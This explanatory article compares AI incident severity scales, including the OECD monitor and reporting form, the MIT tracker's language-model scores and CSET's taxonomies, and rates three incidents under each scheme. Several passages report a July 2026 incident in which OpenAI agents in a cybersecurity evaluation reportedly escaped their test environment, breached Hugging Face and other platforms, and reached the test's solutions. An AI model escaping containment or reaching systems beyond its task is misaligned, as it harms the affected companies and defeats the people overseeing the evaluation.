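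The survey recommended defining thresholds for serious incidents and serious hazards, but Perset and Aranda didn't do so in 2024. They left the assessment of seriousness to be discussed during work on a common reporting framework, which the OECD published as *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025). Under the 2024 definitions, each jurisdiction may decide what is serious, so two countries could each report five serious AI incidents that involved quite different amounts of harm.

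## 2023–2026: how the OECD monitor and reporting form record severity

The OECD has five classes of AI event, from hazard to disaster, and a public monitor with about 19,000 records, but it has not sorted the records into those five classes. The monitor's severity field originally had values such as "injury" and "death". Records from 2025 and the first half of 2026 have only "AI incident" or "AI hazard", and by November 2026 the monitor's pages no longer appeared to show severity. The five classes are options on a separate reporting form, which the monitor doesn't yet accept from the public.

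### Hazard, injury and death

The OECD launched a beta version of the monitor in October 2023, the same week it published its survey of standards. In the launch post, the OECD describes the severity filter as consistent with the survey as far as possible, but the two matched only loosely. The survey's experts were then considering four classes, from hazard to serious incident. The OECD's 2025 paper on a common reporting framework describes the monitor's severity field as "mostly related to physical harm", with values that include hazard, injury and death.

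Those values suit a car crash but don't obviously fit a wrongful arrest or a biased hiring system, although the OECD counts violations of rights as harm. The field may have had other values, but the paper doesn't list any.

The three values resemble the FDA's labels for medical-device reports, which are death, injury and malfunction. Like "malfunction", "hazard" covers events that harmed nobody, but an OECD hazard can exist without any fault. For example, in November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gave the label "hazard" to a forecast that AI could eliminate 800,000 German jobs over 15 years.

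The OECD documents no connection between its severity values and the FDA's labels. The launch post mentions only the survey, and the 2025 paper's references include no medical-device source. The survey did quote the EU's device regulation, but that law doesn't separate deaths from injuries. The OECD's own product-recall portal is a closer parallel, since its entries describe the hazard and possible injuries, but the OECD doesn't name it as the source of the severity values either. Anyone who records accidents is likely to distinguish deaths from injuries, so the similarity to the FDA's labels doesn't show that the OECD borrowed from them.

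### The same value for a dent and a death

By 2025 the monitor's records had different severity values. The October record of Tesla's robotaxi crashes, which involved minor damage, has the value "AI incident". So do *China’s AI-Driven Vehicles Face Safety Scrutiny* (OECD, 2025), which covers a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian, and *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (OECD, 2025). The OECD defines an incident that leads to a death as a *serious* AI incident.

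The OECD's *Tesla AI-Driven Vehicle Crashes Spark Safety Concerns in the US* (2026), a third fatal case, is also labelled an ordinary "AI incident", even though it was unclear whether Tesla's driver-assistance system was on at the time. A search for "serious AI incident" would have missed all three cases, though three records don't prove that the monitor never used that value.

By November 2026 the severity line seems to have disappeared. The OECD's *NHTSA Investigates Avride-Uber Robotaxi Crashes in Texas* (2026) covers 16 crashes, one of which caused a minor injury. A copy from that month shows the types of harm and the people affected but not severity. The OECD's methodology page still listed severity among the details a language model generates for each record, so the OECD may have hidden the field without deleting it.

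The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* still uses the words "death" and "injury", but as types of harm. This is more useful than giving every harmful event the same severity value, but it can mislead anyone who counts deaths without first removing hazard records, which list harms that might happen. In mid-November, for example, the monitor listed "Physical (death)" for a cruise missile that an Israeli company had just unveiled.

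The table shows how the values have differed.

| Where | Severity values | Where deaths and injuries appear |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor, as the 2025 paper describes it | Hazard, injury, death | Severity |
| Monitor records from 2025 to mid-2026 | AI hazard, AI incident | Type of harm |
| Monitor pages in November 2026 | None shown | Type of harm |
| Reporting form, 2025 | Hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident, disaster, other | Optional field for quantified harm |

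### How the OECD built the reporting form

The OECD designed the form so that governments, companies and members of the public could report AI incidents in the same format. Its staff began with four sources: the OECD's framework for classifying AI systems, the AI Incident Database, the product-recall portal and the monitor. They found 88 candidate criteria, 17 of them about the details of harm.

The OECD kept ten criteria that appeared in at least three of the four sources, such as the country and the groups affected. It added 19 others that provided essential information, for a total of 29. According to the OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, feedback from policymakers and AI experts also influenced the choice.

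Seven of the 29 are mandatory:

- title
- description
- how the AI system is related to the incident
- information about the person submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity
- type of harm

The form requires a severity rating but makes the date, the country and the name of the AI system optional. Most people would find the date easier to supply than the rating. The form gives no threshold for "serious" or "disaster". It cites the 2023 survey for its severity options, although the OECD added "disaster" to its classes only in 2024.

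Ratings may also depend on who fills in the form. If a chatbot gives a patient dangerous medical advice, the developer might choose "incident" and the patient's family "serious incident". The form includes a question about the submitter's connection to the event, so analysts could check whether companies tend to give lower ratings than victims.

### Ticking more than one severity class

Severity is a multi-selection field, so a reporter can tick several classes for the same event. This is sometimes helpful. For example, if a delivery robot bruises a pedestrian, and 500 other robots have the same fault and could run someone over, the reporter could tick "incident" for the bruise and "serious hazard" for the remaining danger.

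The OECD's classes for actual harm are nested, so several can be correct for the same event. Suppose three people each report a different disaster. One ticks only "disaster", another also ticks "serious incident", and the third ticks all three classes. Their reports contain six ticks for three events, and a chart of the ticks would make half of the events look less severe than disasters.

Researchers could avoid this by using only the highest class of actual harm in each report and counting hazards separately, but the OECD doesn't give a rule for this. The OECD could also have allowed only one answer, as it does elsewhere on the form for how widely an AI system is deployed and how autonomously it acts. The "other" option lets reporters write in their own level, so someone used to CSET's old scale could enter "moderate".

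A separate, optional field for quantified harm lists economic losses, death, injury, the number of people affected, compensation and "other". Numbers in this field would show how many people died, which the severity class can't show. But the published form presents the field as a list of boxes to tick and doesn't show where to enter a number. A tick beside "death" would still help to catch mistakes, since a fatal incident that isn't marked as serious contradicts the OECD's definitions. The OECD lets national authorities make more of the criteria mandatory, so a regulator could require the figures.

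The monitor does not yet show how people use these options. In 2025 the OECD planned to test the form by opening the monitor to outside submissions, but in December 2026 its methodology page still described the submission process as "currently being developed". The OECD also wanted to apply the form's criteria to records based on news articles. By November 2026 some of those records included the form's categories for autonomy and business function, but none of the newest ones showed its severity classes.

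### From a news event to a record

For now, all of the monitor's records begin with the news. Event Registry, the news platform that supplies the articles, groups those about the same happening into an "event". The OECD describes what happens next:

1. The monitor retrieves events tagged with AI-related concepts, such as machine learning or self-driving cars. There are about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, removes events that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, then uses a summary of each remaining event to class it as an incident, a hazard or unrelated.
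3. The same two models class each article separately, and the most common answer decides the class of the event. If GPT-4o calls an event an incident but two of its three articles are about a hazard, the event becomes a hazard.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary, types of harm, severity and other details from the top three articles, which must come from different outlets.
5. The monitor finds the ten existing records with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If it doesn't, the monitor creates a new record.

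The severity value therefore depends on which three articles the monitor selects. It ranks articles by each outlet's standing in its own country, which favours large national outlets. If a local newspaper that has spoken to the hospital ranks fourth, o3-mini won't use its article.

Steps 3 and 4 may also conflict. Step 3 classifies the event as an incident or a hazard by a vote across all the articles, but in step 4 o3-mini fills in severity from only three of them. In the records from 2025 and early 2026, severity had the same two values, incident and hazard. The OECD doesn't explain which result takes priority if they disagree.

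The OECD has used this method since November 2024. Before then, it used older machine-learning techniques, and it is still re-annotating the earlier records. One of them, *Nearly 50% of voters say deepfakes had some influence on election decision*, had no severity value or type of harm in April 2026. A change in recorded severity between 2023 and 2025 could easily reflect the new method rather than a change in the events.

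The methodology page may be out of date. The monitor's explanations of its decisions mention classes called "complementary information" and "beneficial use", which the page doesn't list. The OECD may have changed the models as well.

### When a victim dies a week later

The monitor currently generates a record's details once, when it adds the record, so they can become outdated if the harm gets worse. For example, if a driverless taxi hits a cyclist on 1 June and she dies in hospital on 8 June, details generated before her death would not include it.

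The monitor adds the crash on 2 June. The three chosen articles all describe an injured cyclist, so o3-mini enters "Physical (injury)" as the type of harm and, under the values used until mid-2026, "AI incident" as the severity. The monitor can add more articles to the record for about four days, but they don't change either value.

News of the cyclist's death appears on 8 June, after that period has ended. If o3-mini matches the new articles to the existing record, the monitor adds them to it, but the record still lists only an injury. Otherwise, the monitor creates a second record with "Physical (death)". The OECD warns that late articles are likely to become a separate event. A researcher would then find two incidents, an injury and a death, for a single crash with one victim.

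Both records would have the severity value "AI incident", so it wouldn't reveal the mistake. With the monitor's older values, the first record would be labeled "injury" and the second "death". Under aviation's 30-day rule, the cyclist's injury would count as fatal. The OECD plans to let outsiders add information to existing records once submissions open, so someone could then report her death.

The monitor has already split one real event, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026, into at least four records. The summary in the first, the OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), does not mention OpenAI. A day later, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) named the company and reported that no customer data had been stolen. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day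 Breach* (2026) added that the attack had lasted from 11 to 13 July and that OpenAI had taken days to notice it. Only the last of the four, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), includes the breach of four other platforms. Judging the severity of the whole attack would require finding and combining all four records, and a simple count would treat it as four incidents.

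A single OECD record can also cover several events. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi AI Failures Lead to Safety Incidents and Regulatory Scrutiny* (2025) combines a robotaxi that drove into a police standoff, others that passed stopped school buses, a man who hid in the boot of another, and articles about Waymo's growing number of paid trips. The whole record has one severity value, "AI incident", and one type of harm, "Physical (injury)". According to the explanation attached to one article about the school buses, nobody had been injured. Another article describes a pedestrian being run over, so the injury label may be right only for that event.

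### No published accuracy test

The OECD does not appear to have published a test of how accurate the severity values are. Its methodology page names the language models but gives no error rate. The abstract of its February 2026 paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, describes 14 themes in the monitor's data and how media coverage of each has changed, but does not mention a check on severity.

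The Waymo record allows a small, informal check, because the monitor classed several articles about the man in the boot. It labelled at least four of them an incident because the car had failed to detect him. It labelled a Mashable article a hazard because the AI system had not malfunctioned and nobody had come to harm. The hazard label fits the OECD's definitions better, but the incident label would win a vote among those five articles. Three of the four "incident" articles have the same headline, so they may be copies of a single story, which would then be counted three times.

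We can't estimate how often the monitor is wrong from one disagreement. The OECD could have two people read all the articles for a random sample of records, rate the events independently and compare their ratings with the monitor's. The sample would need to include plenty of deaths and near misses, because a model could rate routine scams accurately and still misjudge the most serious cases.

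## 2025–2026: severity scores assigned by a language model in the MIT tracker

The language model behind the OECD monitor assigned one of two severity values, "AI incident" or "AI hazard". The model behind the MIT AI Incident Tracker scores each incident from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic") for each of thirteen kinds of harm, up from ten in 2025. CSET rated 100 AIID incidents on its 2021 scale, while the tracker covered 1,600 by November 2026, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*.

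### What each level means

The most detailed severity criteria come from MIT FutureTech, which gave them to experts in a forecasting study of AI risks. The group credits them to CSET and Simon Mylius, the engineer who developed the tracker. The tracker's own instructions may differ from these criteria in places. The criteria cover the original ten kinds of harm, and the table shows three of them.

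| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | None, or under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Breach of up to 1,000 people's identifiable data |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Breach of up to 1 million people's identifiable data |
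| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Breach affecting more than 1 million people, up to a collapse of privacy across a society |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Total surveillance state, or global loss of privacy |

The level names sound milder than the harms they cover. An accident that paralyses someone is rated "minor" because nobody died, and election interference is also rated "minor" under the criteria for democratic norms. Anyone who reads "minor" in a chart without checking the criteria will probably imagine something much less serious.

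Because the scale has to include human extinction, it has few levels left for the incidents in the database. "Casualties" at level 3 evidently means deaths, since injuries without deaths belong at level 2. One death and 99 deaths therefore get the same score, and level 4 runs from about 100 deaths to a million. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) reproduces a few of the tracker's scores that fit these criteria. An incident that harmed warehouse workers has a 2 for physical harm, and a 2018 incident that harmed airline passengers and crew, presumably the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, has a 4.

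For financial losses, levels 2 to 4 each span a factor of 100. Level 4 stops at $10 billion and level 5 starts at $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss has no level. This gap may be a typing error, but a model that follows the criteria literally would have no basis for choosing a level.

Some of the tracker's financial scores look too high. Giudici and colleagues analysed a 10 June 2026 export of the tracker's data, in which ten of the 1,498 incidents scored 5 for direct financial harm. Under the published criteria, each of the ten would have cost at least $100 billion, which is hard to believe. The model may have counted falls in companies' market value as direct losses or overrated some of the incidents, or the tracker may use lower thresholds than the forecasting study did. The ten records are worth reading before relying on the scores to study the costliest AI failures.

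Privacy is unusual among the intangible harms because raters can count the people whose data leaked. The criteria for differential treatment have no numbers. "Noticeable bias" counts as negligible, "clear to systemic discrimination" as minor, and "widespread to institutionalized discrimination" as substantial. A biased hiring tool that many employers use could count as either "systemic" or "widespread", so two careful raters might well give it different scores. CSET's 2021 scale had the same problem with the words "significantly" and "seriously".

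### What MIT borrowed and what it added

The current version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* credits CSET for the original ten categories, nine of which correspond to harms in CSET's second taxonomy. The tenth is privacy, which CSET had left for a possible later edition.

The origin of the five levels is less clear. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* described the whole severity scale as based on CSET's taxonomy. CSET has two taxonomies, and MIT doesn't specify which one the levels came from, but only the first has severity levels. Three of MIT's level names, "negligible", "minor" and "severe", appear in the same positions in CSET's 2021 scale. Mylius may have started from that scale and replaced "moderate" with "substantial" and "critical" with "catastrophic".

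"Negligible" and "catastrophic" are also the lowest and highest categories in the US military's MIL-STD-882E, which likewise uses dollar thresholds. Mylius could easily have known such scales. His MIT FutureTech staff profile, *Simon Mylius*, describes him as a chartered engineer who led systems engineering teams for over a decade and has applied a hazard analysis method to advanced AI. Without a citation, though, his background doesn't establish that MIT's scale borrowed from them. The thresholds also differ widely. One death or a $10 million loss is catastrophic in the military standard but only "substantial" on MIT's scale.

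MIT claims to have added the "quantifiable criteria", such as dollar ranges and numbers of people affected. CSET's 2021 scale had no such figures. With numbers, two raters who read that a scam cost its victims $3 million should choose the same level without agreeing on what "material" means.

The criteria from the forecasting study also leave out harm that nearly occurred, which CSET's 2021 scale counts at most levels. If a self-driving car narrowly misses a crowd, the physical harm is "negligible" under a literal reading, because nobody was hurt. The tracker's scores are therefore better suited to studying the harm that incidents caused than the harm they could have caused.

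### Separating the description from the rating

In April 2025, Mylius described a tool that sent two API requests per incident to the latest version of Claude Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic.

1. In the classification call, the model reads the news reports attached to the incident. It writes a summary, lists the reported harms by category and assigns the incident to categories of risk and cause.
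2. In the severity call, the model receives the structured information about the harms, without the reports' commentary, and scores the severity in each category.

Mylius separated the calls because he found that commentary in the reports contributed to wrong classifications. Suppose a newspaper describes a warehouse robot's malfunction as a "rampage", although the robot only bruised one worker. A model scoring the full article might give too much weight to the word "rampage". In the separate severity call, the model would be given only the fact that one worker was bruised, which is a minor injury and scores a 1.

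Separating the severity call from the classification call reduces the influence of dramatic language but doesn't prevent factual mistakes, because the severity call depends on the classification call's summary. If the summary leaves out a second worker who broke an arm, the model can't detect the omission because it no longer has the articles. Its score could be reasonable for the injuries in the summary but wrong for the incident.

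The tool stores a short justification for every decision, which users can read if they doubt a score. It also rates its confidence in the analysis of each incident, based on whether the reports contained enough information. Users can set aside incidents with too little evidence, although this helps only if the model can detect when information is missing. CSET's published annotations from 2021 include no comparable explanation for individual severity levels.

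An early version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident View* listed separate direct and indirect severity scores for each kind of harm. By June 2026 the data also included "inferred" severity, which the model works out from other information about the incident. With three scores for each of ten kinds of harm, every incident had 30 severity scores, for a total of 44,940 across the export.

Mixing the direct and inferred scores would make incidents look worse than using the direct scores alone. Giudici and colleagues calculated how far the scores for each kind of harm lean towards the top of the scale. The inferred scores leaned further than the direct ones for nine of the ten kinds, with the largest difference for financial harm, and the two were equal for malicious content. A researcher who wants to know what the news reports described should use the direct scores and say so when publishing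 the results.

MIT's scale defines levels 1 to 5, but Giudici and colleagues found values from 0 to 5 in the export. They took 0 to mean that no severity was recorded. That is a sensible guess, though level 1 already includes incidents with no reported harm. Researchers who treat 0 as missing data could get different results from those who treat it as the lowest level.

### The tracker under Arcola AI

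MIT now credits Arcola AI with the pipeline. The main documented change to the scale is that it has three new categories: psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. These were probably added after June 2026, since that month's export and MIT's evaluation both have ten categories.

Psychological harm was an obvious omission from the tracker's original categories, and CSET's first taxonomy had a field for it. If someone's face appeared in a fake pornographic video, the tracker could record related harms, such as malicious content or a breach of privacy, but not the person's distress. The thresholds given to the forecasting experts don't cover the three added categories, so a 3 for psychological harm is harder to interpret than a 3 for financial loss.

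Adding categories can also make the same incidents look more severe. The MIT AI Risk Initiative lets users chart incidents by their highest score in any category. An incident that scored no higher than 2 in the original categories moves from "minor" to "severe" if it then receives a 4 for psychological harm. Comparisons with older data should therefore use only the original ten categories.

MIT doesn't mention the two separate calls in its descriptions of the new pipeline, so it is unclear whether Arcola AI kept them. The model may also have changed since June 2026, when the tracker still used Claude Sonnet 4 and MIT planned to reclassify the whole database with a newer model and revised instructions. Scores from before and after such an update may not be comparable, so anyone who publishes results from the tracker should give the date of the export.

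### Spot checks and a ten-incident pilot

Mylius provided the first evidence on accuracy, estimating from informal spot checks that about 20% of incidents might have a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. Disagreements were more common in categories that depend on wording, such as discrimination, than in those with numerical criteria. Ratings for a few incidents differed by much more, which Mylius attributed in some cases to sparse or inconsistent news reports.

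The 20% figure is hard to interpret because each incident had scores in ten categories. If one incident in five had a single wrong score, only 2% of all scores were wrong. If the figure refers to each incident's highest score, it is more worrying, because that score determines whether the incident appears in a search for severe cases.

MIT later claimed that the tool performs about as consistently as human experts, citing a forthcoming article. The closest published evidence is a pilot study, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), which reaches a similar conclusion, though nothing in it identifies it as that article. In November 2026 MIT still stated on the tracker's home page that it had not completed a systematic validation study.

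For the pilot, two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research each read the reports on ten AIID incidents. They used the same criteria as the language models and no outside information. They rated the incidents separately, then discussed their differences and agreed on a rating for each item. MIT compared the ratings of eight language models with these agreed ratings.

MIT measured agreement on severity with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of the distance between the levels. A 1 against a 4 counts nine times as much as a 2 against a 3. The formula is:

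weighted κ = 1 − (average penalty observed / average penalty expected by chance)

Squaring the distance treats the levels as evenly spaced, which an ordinal scale doesn't guarantee.

The two reviewers' kappa for severity was 0.31, which MIT calls "fair", the second-lowest of its five labels for agreement above chance. They agreed more on which risk class of the EU's AI Act applied, with a kappa of 0.56. For comparison, the spine-surgery reviewers, who had trained together, had an intraclass correlation of 0.74 for severity. This statistic is usually close to quadratic weighted kappa on the same data.

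The two reviewers may still have given the same score most of the time, since "negligible" is the obvious rating for most kinds of harm in most incidents. If so, they disagreed mainly about the cases that matter most to someone studying severe harm.

Several of the eight models matched or exceeded the reviewers' 0.31 without any change to their instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 exceeded it by the widest margins. This suggests that the models were not obviously worse than people at applying these criteria, which is encouraging for the method. But 0.31 is a low standard, and the comparison also favours the models.

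MIT compared the reviewers with each other but compared the models with the reviewers' consensus. If one reviewer gives an incident a 2 and the other a 4, and they settle on a 3, the reviewers are two levels apart, for a penalty of 4, but each is only one level from the consensus, for a penalty of 1. By the test MIT applied to the models, each reviewer would also beat the human baseline. A fairer test would compare the models and additional human raters with a consensus that none of them had helped reach.

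The sample was also small. Each reviewer's 100 severity ratings came from only ten incidents, so one confusing news story could affect ten ratings. MIT chose one incident from each of its seven risk domains and one more from each of the three most common domains. This ensured variety but made the sample unrepresentative. Socioeconomic and environmental harms made up 24 of the 1,498 incidents in the June export and one of the ten in the sample, while incidents involving malicious actors made up 567 of the export and only two of the sample.

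MIT also ran each model three times on every incident to test whether its answers stayed the same. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, averaging 94% across all five sets of categories that MIT tested. Haiku 4.5 was the least consistent, averaging 69%, although it was among the best models at matching human severity ratings. MIT identified Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 as the strongest candidates to replace Sonnet 4 because both performed well on nearly all five sets.

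After MIT revised the instructions for the AI Act's risk classes, Opus 4.6 reached the human baseline on every set. But MIT had chosen the model and revised the instructions using the same ten incidents, so Opus may do worse on new ones. MIT acknowledges this and plans a larger study that sets aside some human-reviewed incidents for testing.

That study would also need to include enough severe incidents. MIT warns that language models sometimes invent details or cluster their ratings in a narrow part of a scale. Ten incidents are too few to show whether a model consistently avoids 4s and 5s or uses them too freely, as the ten catastrophic financial scores suggest. The pilot tested only the original ten categories, so it provides no evidence about psychological harm, epistemic harm or child sexual exploitation.

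### No harm, small harm and harm spread over many events

In the June 2026 export, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents (78%) had a score of 1, or "negligible", for direct financial harm. That score covers both incidents with no reported harm and losses of thousands of dollars, so a family that loses its entire savings of $9,000 would get the same score as one that loses nothing. The scores therefore can't show how many incidents involved a financial loss, which is a more basic question than how severe the losses were.

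An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* reported that only one incident had scored above 1 for direct environmental damage. The count could be this low even if AI does considerable harm to the environment, because effects such as data centres' electricity and water use add up gradually and rarely produce a news story about a single event.

The criteria also support Mylius's caution about comparing levels across different kinds of harm. Level 2 covers a lost limb, a $20,000 theft and a widespread misinformation campaign. Yet the MIT AI Risk Initiative offers a search that ranks incidents by their highest score in any category. The ranking is useful for finding incidents to read, but it treats the same level as equally severe in every category.

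MIT also warns that the tracker misses diffuse harms that build up over many events, such as the loss of jobs to AI. Harms that the scale does measure can be missed in the same way. If a scam takes $5,000 from each of 10,000 people and the database records each theft as a separate incident, each one counts as negligible. A single record of the whole scam would show a loss of $50 million, which counts as substantial. The severity score therefore depends partly on how the AIID's editors divide events into incidents.

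The problem starts with the news coverage, so a better model would not solve it. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that databases built from news reports contain too many dramatic events and too few chronic ones. The team, which includes Mylius, used a language model to estimate how many separate cases of harm each AIID record contained, rather than to rate severity.

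They tested the approach on conversations in which US users sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. The model found two matching incidents from 2024 and 12 from 2025. It estimated that the 2025 incidents involved between 10,014 and 110,025 such conversations, presumably because three of the records combined the experiences of many people. The count is very uncertain, since the upper estimate is about 11 times the lower one. But it still distinguishes records about one person from records about thousands, a difference that physical-harm scores could miss if the reports confirm only a few deaths.

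## Three incidents rated under each scheme

Applying the severity schemes to the same events shows most clearly how they differ. This section rates a road death, a benefits scandal whose main harms were debt and discrimination, and a computer break-in that did limited damage but showed what AI agents could do.

An Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, one night in March 2018. *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018* (Beene and Levin, 2019) reports, citing documents from US investigators, that Uber had not programmed the car to recognise jaywalkers.

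The Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. DutchNews.nl (2024) reports that between 2004 and 2019 parents had to repay all the benefit they had ever received, sometimes because of tiny mistakes, and that social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families. People from ethnic minorities suffered disproportionately, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). The scandal brought down the government in January 2021.

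In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and entered Hugging Face's production systems. They allegedly reached the test's solutions before Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604*.

### Fifteen ratings, one of them recorded

A dagger in the table marks the author's own reading of the published definitions, for cases where no recorded value turned up.

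| Scheme | Herzberg's death | Dutch benefits scandal | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSETv0, severity | Severe† | Severe† | Moderate† |
| CSETv1, tangible harm level | Harm event† | Harm event† | Harm event† |
| OECD classes | Serious AI incident† | Serious AI incident† | AI incident, and also a serious AI hazard† |
| OECD monitor, severity field | AI incident† | AI incident† | AI incident |
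| MIT scale, 1 to 5 | 3, substantial (physical harm)† | 4, severe (financial loss)† | At least 2, minor (financial loss)† |

The only recorded value comes from the OECD monitor's record of 21 July 2026. The AI Incident Database's entries for Herzberg's death and the Dutch scandal list both CSET taxonomies and MIT's among those applied, but display no severity rating or tangible harm level. Annotators may still have filled in those fields, because the website seems to show only some of the annotations. Its entry for Incident 8, about Uber cars that ran red lights, displays six CSETv0 fields, such as the level of autonomy, but not severity. The downloadable database may contain the remaining annotations.

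The AIID's entry for the break-in lists no taxonomies, and CSET had stopped annotating incidents two years earlier. MIT publishes its severity scores in an interactive table on its site, but scores for these three incidents could not be found. The MIT ratings here use the forecasting study's criteria, which may differ from the tracker's instructions. They also leave out categories without published thresholds, such as psychological harm, where the Dutch scandal might score even higher.

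### Herzberg's death

Herzberg's death would be "severe" on CSET's 2021 scale, which puts a single death at its second-highest level. It would be only "substantial" under MIT's criteria, which put a single death in the middle and leave room above it for much larger disasters.

CSETv1's harm level records only that harm occurred, and the death appears in a separate count. The OECD's classes do slightly better, since any death makes an incident serious, but the severity field in its monitor has not reflected that distinction. The OECD's *Waymo Autonomous Vehicles Involved in Animal Deaths and Safety Concerns* (2025), which covers the deaths of a cat and a dog, lists the severity as "AI incident" and the harm type as "Physical (death)". Herzberg's death in the Tempe crash would probably have received the same two values, and only the field for affected stakeholders, which is "Other" for the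 pets, would have shown that a person had died.

Read naturally, the 2021 definition makes this crash "severe," but CSET's annotators may have chosen another level. At least one fatal incident among their 100 is rated neither "severe" nor "critical," and it could be this one. Police said the Uber car's safety driver was streaming a television show until about the time of the crash. The NTSB later recommended that states require companies testing automated cars to have a plan for inattentive operators. The 2021 definitions give no rule for shared responsibility, so an annotator who blamed the driver more than the software might have chosen a lower level.

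Under CSET's 2023 framework, the crash counts as an AI harm, so "harm event" is one of the more certain readings in the table.

### The Dutch benefits scandal

The OECD monitor's original severity values, which included hazard, injury and death, would have fit this case poorly. The broader scales apply to the scandal only because they include criteria for money or rights.

On CSET's 2021 scale, it meets the definition of "severe" because it significantly disrupted people's finances and civil liberties on a national scale. The government's resignation, a political disruption, is an argument for "critical", which requires *serious* disruption of financial, social or political interests on a national or global scale. But the resignation may be better understood as ministers taking responsibility for the harm than as part of it, so "severe" seems the better rating.

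MIT's financial score depends on how much the families repaid, which news reports give only loosely. One article attached to the AIID's entry counts 26,000 families, and DutchNews.nl puts the repayments at "thousands of euros" each. An average of €5,000 would make the total €130 million, above MIT's $100 million threshold for level 4, but an average of €3,000 would make it €78 million, or roughly $90 million, and lower the score to 3. For differential treatment, a score of 3 looks right because MIT's criteria put "institutionalized" discrimination at that level, and the tax office admitted subjecting 11,000 people to extra scrutiny because they had dual nationality.

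All these ratings cover the whole scandal, though the algorithm caused only part of it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 101* attributes the false accusations "in part" to an algorithm that treated a second nationality as a risk factor. Officials also made decisions, and the law allowed harsh repayments. Someone rating only the harm that would not have occurred without the algorithm might choose a lower level, but would need to know how many of the families it had flagged.

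CSETv1 has a rule about direct links between AI and harm. In public notes on this incident, one annotator recorded "financial harm and intangible harm" and added that the fraud detection model was described as a "self-learning black box algorithm". That description probably mattered because CSETv1 excludes rule-based software. If the tax office had used a fixed checklist that gave points for a second nationality, the same families could have ended up with the same debts, and CSETv1 would not have counted an AI harm. The "harm event" level reflects only the debts, not the discrimination.

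The OECD monitor would probably have used "AI incident" here too. It gave that severity value to *HMRC AI System Wrongly Cuts Child Benefits for Thousands* (2025), its record of a British anti-fraud system that relied on incomplete travel data. That record lists only economic or property harm. A record of the Dutch case should also list harm to fundamental rights, since the coded fields would otherwise omit the discrimination.

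Two of the six reports attached to the AIID's entry on the tax scandal are about a different system, a welfare algorithm in Rotterdam. MIT's model bases its severity scores on the attached reports, so the Rotterdam articles could affect the scores for the tax scandal.

A language model's label for this incident has changed without new evidence. MIT's label for the main cause was "Other" in one copy of the entry and is "AI" in a later Japanese copy, the AI Incident Database's *インシデント 101*, although both copies have the same six reports. The label isn't a severity score, but MIT's severity scores also come from a language model and could change in the same way.

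### The Hugging Face break-in

The break-in ranks below Herzberg's death and the Dutch scandal on damage alone. The OECD's 21 July record reports that no customer data was stolen, while its 28 July record refers to stolen data and disruption across several platforms. The break-in fits CSET's 2021 definition of "moderate" if it materially affected the companies' interests, though someone who considered the damage limited could defend "minor". The rating on MIT's scale depends on the cost, which is unknown. Investigating and repairing a breach that lasted several days almost certainly cost more than $10,000, enough for a 2. A cost above $1 million would make it a 3.

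Under CSETv1, the break-in is a harm event if the response cost money or the affected systems worked less well for a time, because CSET counts both financial loss and reduced effectiveness of infrastructure as harm. If neither happened, the level is "issue" rather than "near miss", because a near miss requires luck or an unusual intervention, and containing an intrusion is ordinary work for security staff.

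The monitor's records are inconsistent about whether any harm occurred. It has at least three records of the break-in besides the four already described. The explanations in two of them, the OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) and *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026), call the event an incident. But the explanation in the OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) calls it a hazard because "no direct harm has occurred yet", although the summary at the top of the same record reports breaches at Hugging Face and another company, Modal. A researcher who opened only that record could count a real break-in as a potential one.

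Matching the records by date wouldn't reliably catch the duplicates either. The "Skynet Day" record dates the break-in to 22 July, but the AIID gives 11 July.

Under the OECD's classes, the break-in looks like an ordinary incident. The monitor's explanation of 21 July describes it as a disruption of critical infrastructure. Even if Hugging Face qualifies as critical infrastructure, a disruption must be both serious and irreversible to count as a *serious* incident, and Hugging Face contained this one.

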